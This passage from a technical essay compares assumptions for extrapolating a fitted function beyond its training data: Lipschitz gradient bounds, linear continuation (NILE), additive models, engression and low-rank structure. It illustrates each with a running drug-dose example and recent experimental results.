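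### The choice of distance

With one input, changing units does not affect the guarantee. If the clinic measures doses in milligrams, δ rises and $K$ falls by the same factor. With several inputs, the units determine how much weight each input gets.

Suppose the response rises by 10 points per unit of dose and by 0.1 points per year of age. A new patient takes a dose from the study but is 20 years older than anyone in it. The extra 20 years raise the response by 2 points. With age in years, the gradient has length 10 and δ is 20, so the bound allows $f$ to change by 200 points. If age is measured in centuries, the slope in age becomes 10 points per century, the gradient has length 14.1 and δ is 0.2, so the bound allows a change of only 2.8 points.

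With well-chosen units, the response is about equally steep in every input. Alternatively, the analyst can assume a separate bound $K_i$ for each input, so that $f$ changes by at most $\sum_i K_i|x_i - z_i|$, which is exactly 2 here, but she then has to justify each $K_i$.

Distance can also be measured in a neural network's hidden layers, where two inputs that are far apart in the raw data may be close. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) derives error bounds at an intermediate layer. These bounds include the Lipschitz constants of the remaining layers and of the best possible predictor, treated as a function of that layer's output.

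A representation can shorten distances safely only if the inputs it merges have similar responses. Suppose the analyst caps every dose at 1 before fitting. A dose of 1.5 then becomes 1, and δ is zero. But if the true responses at 1 and 1.5 units differ, $f$ is not a function of the capped dose, and no value of the second constant is large enough.

The slope of a hidden layer is also a poor guide to the slope of the whole network. Rajput (2026) points out in *The Matching Principle* that multiplying a representation by $c$ and dividing the next stage by $c$ leaves the predictor unchanged but multiplies the squared gradient of the representation by $c^2$.

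The distance between two images' pixel values may have little to do with their meaning. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving it sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels completely, a distance of $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. Adding a bar of six white pixels at the top turns it into a 7, at a distance of $\sqrt6 \approx 2.4$. If the probability of a 7 rises from 0 to 1 over that distance, $K$ must be at least 0.41. With that $K$, the bound allows the probability to change by 2.6 when the line moves sideways. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound rules out no prediction for the shifted image.

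### Which directions to flatten

If the analyst knows how the inputs will move, she can restrict the slope in those directions and leave the others free. Rajput analyses a linear version of this idea for changes that should not affect the label, such as a different stain on a microscope slide. A vector $v$ gives the unpenalised model's sensitivity to each input. A penalty with strength λ and direction matrix Σ′ changes it to

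$$w = (I + 2\lambda\Sigma')^{-1}v.$$

The drift is the mean squared change in the output when the inputs move. It equals $w^\top\Sigma\,w$, where Σ describes how the inputs move. If the penalty omits a direction in which the inputs move, the drift in that direction can remain however large λ is. An equal penalty in every direction, $\Sigma' = cI$, divides the drift by $(1 + 2\lambda c)^2$.

Rajput recommends the equal penalty as a default when the directions are unknown. But in the linear model, it also divides the sensitivity to useful inputs by $1 + 2\lambda c$. For $\lambda c = 1$, the drift falls to a ninth and the useful signal to a third. As $\lambda$ grows, the model approaches a constant, which eliminates the drift but makes the predictions useless. The theorem covers only drift, so it doesn't account for this loss of useful signal.

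### Accuracy under real shifts

The theory leaves open whether flatter networks are more accurate when real data shift, and recent experiments give mixed answers.

Some results favour flatter networks. Rajput reports that penalising the gradient along some set of directions beat unpenalised training in all seven domains he tested, although he did not use the same penalty in each. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that a smaller gradient norm makes very large transformers more robust to out-of-distribution inputs.

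Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They trained many versions of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested which quantities, computed from the original data alone, predict how much accuracy a network loses on corrupted or perturbed copies of the test images. The size of the gradient with respect to the input was among the best single predictors, along with measures of how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. The ranking depended on the architecture and the type of corruption, and they advise against relying on any one measure.

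Their main target was the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. A network can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. A constant classifier, for example, scores about 10% on both and has no gap. The team acknowledges this and limits its main analysis to networks that fit the training data closely, which excludes such extreme cases. Even among those networks, the one with the smallest gap may not be the most accurate. The alterations were also artificial, so the results may not hold for photographs from a new camera or country.

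In other experiments, flattening helped only partly or did clear harm. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) tested spectral normalisation combined with a residual connection in a network trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. The task was to detect unfamiliar images, which is useful but doesn't make the predictions for those images more accurate. For one method trained with labels, the score on photographs of house numbers rose from 0.544 to 0.628, where 0.5 is chance. For a method that needs no labels, the score on the other five CIFAR-10 classes rose from 0.456 to 0.505, which is about chance.

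*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) measured how a tighter bound affects accuracy on unshifted images. Its penalty discourages a network from stretching the distance between a training image and random nearby points. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on handwritten digits, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette-160, a set of larger photographs. Tightening the bound therefore reduced accuracy much more on the harder tasks.

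None of these experiments trains a single architecture with several certified Lipschitz constants and compares the accuracy on a natural shift. Odunlami and colleagues' 90 networks could provide some indirect evidence, because the team already has each network's error on both synthetic and real images. Measuring the networks' slopes relative to their log-odds would show whether the flatter ones transfer better, although differences in architecture would complicate the comparison.

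## When do other assumptions extrapolate further?

A derivative bound gives an interval for $f$ outside the data, but stronger assumptions can give a single value. Analyticity does this when the data are exact, and Fourier features do it when the analyst knows the right period. Other assumptions need neither a formula nor a period, and they differ in how far they extrapolate and in what happens when they are wrong.

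### Continuing in a straight line

The simplest is that $f$ continues along its tangent. Christiansen and colleagues define a class of functions with continuous derivatives that satisfy, at every $x$ outside the support,

$$f(x) = f(x_b) + \nabla f(x_b)\cdot(x - x_b),$$

where $x_b$ is the support point nearest to $x$. If the support has interior, this class meets the uniqueness condition for exact generalisation. In the clinic, it gives 15 points at 1.5 units.

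Linear continuation sets the second-derivative bound $M$ to zero beyond the data, which shrinks the second-order interval to its midpoint. If the true function instead has a constant second derivative of $M$ there, the linear prediction is off by $M\delta^2/2$ at a distance $\delta$ beyond the data.

The assumption is much stricter than it looks when the support has a gap. The tangent from the left edge applies up to the middle of the gap, and the tangent from the right edge applies after that. Since the derivative must be continuous, the two tangents have to be the same line. In the earlier example with a response of 0 at dose 1 and 1 at dose 2, the slope at both edges would have to be exactly 1. We can use the records to refute this, unlike the assumption of a straight line past the end of the study.

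Christiansen and colleagues turn the assumption into a method called NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator), for one input X and one instrument A. Between the smallest and largest observed inputs, the learned function is a spline, a smooth curve built here from 50 simple pieces. Outside that range it follows the tangent. With $r = Y - \hat f(X)$ for the residuals, NILE minimises

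$$\|r\|^2 + \lambda\,\|Pr\|^2 + \gamma \int \hat f''(x)^2\,dx.$$

Here $Pr$ is the part of the residuals that a smooth function of the instrument can predict. If $\hat f = f$, the residuals are the noise term ξ, which the instrument can't predict, so $Pr$ should be close to zero. The last term penalises curvature. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary regression, and hidden confounding biases its estimates. A very large λ gives standard instrumental-variable regression, whose estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. NILE uses the smallest λ at which a statistical test no longer detects a link between the residuals and the instrument. Its worst-case risk converges to the best possible as the sample grows, provided that the function class is correct, the instrument is informative enough and at least one intervention removes the confounding.

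The simulations used data sets of 200 records and averaged results over 100 random true functions. The training inputs had a standard deviation of 0.58, and the interventions set X to fixed values as far out as 2. The two competitors were ordinary regression with the same straight-line continuation and NPREGIV, a flexible instrumental-variable method with no rule for extrapolating.

NPREGIV was slightly better within the range of the data, but NILE had the lower worst-case risk under strong interventions, and its advantage grew with the confounding. Without confounding, the average λ was 0.015 and NILE was indistinguishable from ordinary regression. As the confounding increased, the average λ rose to 2.4 and then 5.1. Christiansen and colleagues suspect that part of the gain comes from extra smoothing, because their algorithm raises the curvature penalty along with λ. NILE also reduced to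 ordinary regression when the instrument had no effect on X.

These functions suited the method because they were all straight outside the middle 90% of the inputs, so about 20 of the 200 records already lay on the straight parts. In a further experiment, the true function curved on each side, with a curvature drawn at random between −κ and κ, for κ from 0 to 4. Predictions got worse as κ rose, but continuing in a straight line still predicted better than the alternatives.

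For a curvature of 4, even a line with the correct slope has an error of 0.5 at a point half a unit past the last record. The squared error is then 0.25, nearly six times the noise variance of 0.043. The experiment also favoured straight lines because upward and downward bends were equally likely, which makes the tangent the right guess on average. This does not hold for drugs whose effects level off, because their response curves all bend the same way.

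### Adding up separate effects

With several inputs, a test case may combine values that each appear in the training data but never appear together. Suppose a study gives some patients drug A, some drug B and some neither, and their average responses are 8, 7 and 2 points. Nobody receives both. If the effects of the two drugs add up, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, then drug A adds $8 - 2 = 6$ points whether or not the patient also takes drug B, and the average response to both is $7 + 6 = 13$ points.

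*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2023) proves that additive models can extrapolate in this way even when the functions $f_i$ are arbitrary. The proof assumes that each feature's marginal distribution does not shift much, although the joint distribution may. It also assumes that the covariance of the features is well conditioned, which excludes features that nearly duplicate each other.

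A short calculation for two features shows what both conditions do. Let $D = f - \hat f$, where both functions are additive, and write $D = c + d_1(X_1) + d_2(X_2)$, with $d_1$ and $d_2$ averaging zero over the training data. Let ρ be the highest correlation in the training data between any function of the first feature and any function of the second. For on/off features, or features that are jointly normal, this is just the size of their ordinary correlation. The cross term $2\,\mathbb{E}[d_1d_2]$ can then cancel at most a fraction ρ of the squared terms:

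$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[D^2] \ge c^2 + (1-\rho)\big(\mathbb{E}[d_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[d_2^2]\big).$$

If each feature keeps its own distribution in the test population, $\mathbb{E}[d_1^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[d_2^2]$ stay the same and the cross term can at most double their sum. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[D^2] \le \frac{2}{1-\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[D^2].$$

In the study, the correlation between taking A and taking B is −0.5, so ρ = 0.5 and the factor is 4. Suppose one third of the next population takes both drugs and two thirds take neither, so each drug is as common as before. If the model is 1 point off for patients on A alone, 1 point off for patients on B alone and 2 points off in the opposite direction for those on neither, its error for the combination is $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$ points. The mean squared error then rises by exactly that factor, from 2 to 8.

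With ρ = 0.99 the factor is 200. If everybody takes the two drugs in equal amounts, ρ is 1 and there is no bound, because we can add any function to $f_1$ and subtract it from $f_2$ without changing the fit.

The assumption fails when the drugs interact. If both act on the same receptor, the combination might give 9 points instead of 13, and no patient's data in the study would show this. Additivity also doesn't help predict the effect of a dose of 1.5 units, since $f_1$ is unknown there.

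### Noise in the dose

So far, noise has only made extrapolation harder. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, study a model in which it helps, because the noise enters before the nonlinear function:

$$Y = g(X + \eta).$$

Suppose patients absorb a little more or less than the prescribed dose, and the response depends on the amount absorbed. A patient who is prescribed 1 unit but absorbs 1.2 shows the effect of 1.2 units, so the records contain information about doses beyond the tested range. If the noise is instead added to the response, as in $Y = g(X) + \eta$, each record describes $g$ only at a tested dose.

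The absorbed dose is unobserved, but the analyst can recover $g$ if it is strictly increasing and η is independent of X with median zero. The median response at dose $x$ is then $g(x)$, and the 90th percentile is $g(x + q)$, where $q$ is the 90th percentile of η. Suppose η is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3. At dose 0.5, the 90th percentile of the response in the clinic is 7.4 points, which is the median response at dose 0.74, so $q = 0.24$. The 90th percentile at dose 1 is then $g(1.24)$. If this is 12.4, the benefit is still rising at the old rate, and if it is about 11, the benefit has started to level off.

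Using higher percentiles, the analyst can follow $g$ up to dose 1.3. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, in general, their method recovers $g$ up to $x_{\max} + \eta_{\max}$, where $x_{\max}$ is the highest training input and $\eta_{\max}$ the largest noise value. The method therefore extrapolates further when $\eta_{\max}$ is larger, and with unbounded noise it can in principle recover $g$ everywhere. In practice, recovering $g$ far beyond $x_{\max}$ would take an enormous sample, because points that far out appear only in the most extreme percentiles.

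An analyst who fits only the mean or the median throws this information away. The method, engression, fits the whole distribution of responses at each input. Its network takes $x$ and a random number ε and produces a simulated response $\hat Y$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}|Y - \hat Y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|\hat Y - \hat Y'|,$$

where $\hat Y'$ is a second simulated response at the same input. The first term favours simulated responses close to the real ones, and the second stops them from collapsing onto the median. The smallest value occurs when the simulated and real distributions match.

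Monotonicity without a slope limit gives ordinary regression no bound outside the data, since an increasing function can rise arbitrarily fast. To compare the methods, Shen and Meinshausen therefore assume that the slope of $g$ lies between 0 and $L$. The table uses their formulas with $L = 10$ to show the largest disagreement between two functions that fit the same clinic records perfectly.

| Dose | Ordinary regression | Engression, median response | Engression, mean response |
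|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 2.1 |

Ordinary regression does twice as well here as under the $2K\delta$ limit because an increasing function can't fall. The mean response is harder to extrapolate than the median because it averages over all absorbed doses. At a prescribed dose of 1.1, some patients absorb up to 1.4 units, which is beyond the range where $g$ is known.

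In simulations with four increasing functions, the training inputs ended at 2 and the noise was normal with a standard deviation of about 1. Over 20 repetitions, engression's estimates of the median stayed close to each other and to the true median for inputs up to about 4, then spread out. Estimates from networks with the same architecture, trained by ordinary regression, spread out as soon as the inputs exceeded 2.

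Shen and Meinshausen also ran a much larger test on real data, using 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science and public health. They predicted each variable from the other in its pair, except that one discrete variable served only as a response. They trained each method on the lower or upper part of the predictor's range and tested it on the rest, which gave 590 combinations of data, direction and split. They chose the neural networks' settings by cross-validation. The table shows how often each method's squared error outside the training range was well above that of the best method.

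| Method | More than 30% above the best | More than double the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 12% | 3% |
| Neural network, absolute loss | 22% | 9% |
| Neural network, squared loss | 41% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% | 28% |

This is strong evidence that engression is a good default when there is one input, but weaker evidence for the mechanism. Unless a relation is linear, the noise model can't hold exactly in both directions, so it was wrong for many of these tasks. Linear regression often came second, and Shen and Meinshausen suggest that the relations outside the training range were close to linear.

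Engression's behaviour under the wrong noise model may explain part of its success. If the noise is added to the response and has the same spread at every dose, the percentiles stay parallel to the median. Noise in the dose can produce parallel percentiles only if the function $g$ is a straight line. Shen and Meinshausen prove a version of this for quadratic functions observed at two inputs, where the fit approaches the line through the two true values. For $x^2 + x$ observed at 1 and 2, that line is $4x - 2$, which gives 14 at $x = 4$, but the true value is 20.

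Other violations could be worse. Suppose a few patients at dose 1 respond unusually strongly for genetic reasons, which raises the 90th percentile at that dose to 16. If we attributed this to noise in the dose, we would conclude that $g(1.24) = 16$, even though the drug's effect may have stopped rising. Hidden confounding is also a problem, because the argument requires η to be independent of the prescribed dose.

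The paper appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B* in 2024. The manual for its R package, CRAN's *Engression Modelling* (2026), describes versions for several inputs and responses, but the theory of how far the method extrapolates mainly covers a single input.

### Reusing shifts seen in training

Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, start from the fact that an unfamiliar input may be a familiar distance from a familiar one. A model can learn how the response changes between pairs of training inputs, then apply the same change at the edge of the data:

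$$\hat f(x) = \Psi\big(f(x'),\, x - x'\big).$$

The known input $x'$ is called the anchor, and Ψ is a neural network trained on pairs from the training data. The paper focuses mainly on whole tasks, where the anchor is a function and the shift is a change in its parameters. For example, given test shots from a cannon at speeds between 30 and 60, the method predicts the trajectory at 65 from the trajectory at 60 and a shift of +5. It treats longer tasks similarly, building a polynomial of degree 9 from one of degree 8 and a new term.

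If the new task's parameters are unknown, the method has to infer the anchor and the shift from a few observations of that task. In the clinic, this would mean already having some responses to the new treatment. Ousherovitch and Wang report large improvements over existing methods, on functions and in fine-tuning language models. They stress that the new task must be related to the training tasks by transformations like those seen in training.

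Splitting an input into anchor and shift doesn't by itself determine the answer, because their combination is still new and an unrestricted Ψ could output anything for it. The drug combination had the same problem, and additivity solved it. A more general restriction is *low rank*. Arrange the responses in a table with one row per anchor and one column per shift. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which weighted sums can produce all the others. For the clinic's records, the table is:

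| Anchor dose | Shift −0.25 | No shift | Shift +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 10 | ? |

The first two rows are not multiples of each other, so the rank is at least 2. If it is exactly 2, the last row must be a weighted sum of the others. To match the first two columns, that sum must be three times the second row minus twice the first, so the missing response at 1.5 units is $3 \times 10 - 2 \times 7.5 = 15$.

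Rank 2 allows sines as well as straight lines, because $\sin(x + s) = \sin x \cos s + \cos x \sin s$. Exact data from one window would therefore be enough to continue the sine without knowing its period. But the weights amplify errors in the data. If the two responses in the last column are each off by up to 0.1, the prediction can move by 0.5, even if the weights are exact.

As with $K$, the records can refute a proposed rank but can't confirm it. If the drug levels off at 11 points, the full table has rank 3, but the entries the analyst can see are unchanged. If rank 3 is allowed, the missing entry could be any number.

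### Is a derivative bound weaker and safer?

The table compares these assumptions with a gradient bound, for an analyst with perfect data.

| Assumption | Output | Reach | Result when false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound $K$ | An interval that widens by $2K$ per unit past the end of the data | Any distance | The truth can lie outside the interval by any amount |
| Straight-line continuation | One value | Any distance | An error of $M\delta^2/2$ for constant curvature $M$ |
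| Additive effects | One value | New combinations of familiar values | An error equal to the missing interaction |
| Noise inside an increasing function | One value for the median | Up to $\eta_{\max}$ past the data | Close to a straight line in some cases, badly wrong in others |
| Low rank | One value | Familiar shifts from familiar anchors | An error of any size |

Assuming a gradient bound is weaker, and therefore safer, than assuming that $f$ continues in a straight line past the end of a one-dimensional study. If $f$ follows its tangent past the edge, its slope there equals its slope at the edge, so any $K$ that holds in the study also holds beyond it. An analyst who assumes the line must therefore accept the interval from 5 to 15 at 1.5 units. The bound can also hold when the line is wrong. If a drug's effect levels off at 11, it satisfies the bound, but the line misses by 4 points.

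A bound on the derivative can fail even when additivity holds, so it is not a weaker assumption. In the two-drug study, a bound of $K = 6$ fits all three groups, since the steepest change between them is the 6-point rise from drug A over a distance of 1. The patients on neither drug are $\sqrt2$ away from the combination, so the bound implies that the response to both drugs is at most $2 + 6\sqrt2 \approx 10.5$. If the effects add up, the response is 13, which is outside the interval. When both effects are linear, an additive function that rises by 6 in one direction and 5 in the other has a gradient of length 7.8, so $K$ would have to be larger, but nobody could tell this from the records.

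The assumptions behind engression also don't imply a gradient bound, because they require $g$ to be increasing but don't limit how fast it increases. If the benefit climbs at 40 points per unit from dose 1.1 onwards, it reaches 19 points at 1.3. With $\eta_{\max} = 0.3$ and enough records, engression could recover that value. An analyst who relied on $K = 10$ would report an interval from 7 to 13, which excludes it.

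When a derivative bound is false, its interval can be as misleading as a single number. If the response rises at 50 points per unit beyond the doses studied, it reaches 35 at 1.5 units, which is 20 above both the straight-line prediction and the upper end of the interval. A bound of $K = 50$ would have included this value, but the interval would run from −15 to 35, too wide to help a doctor choose a dose.
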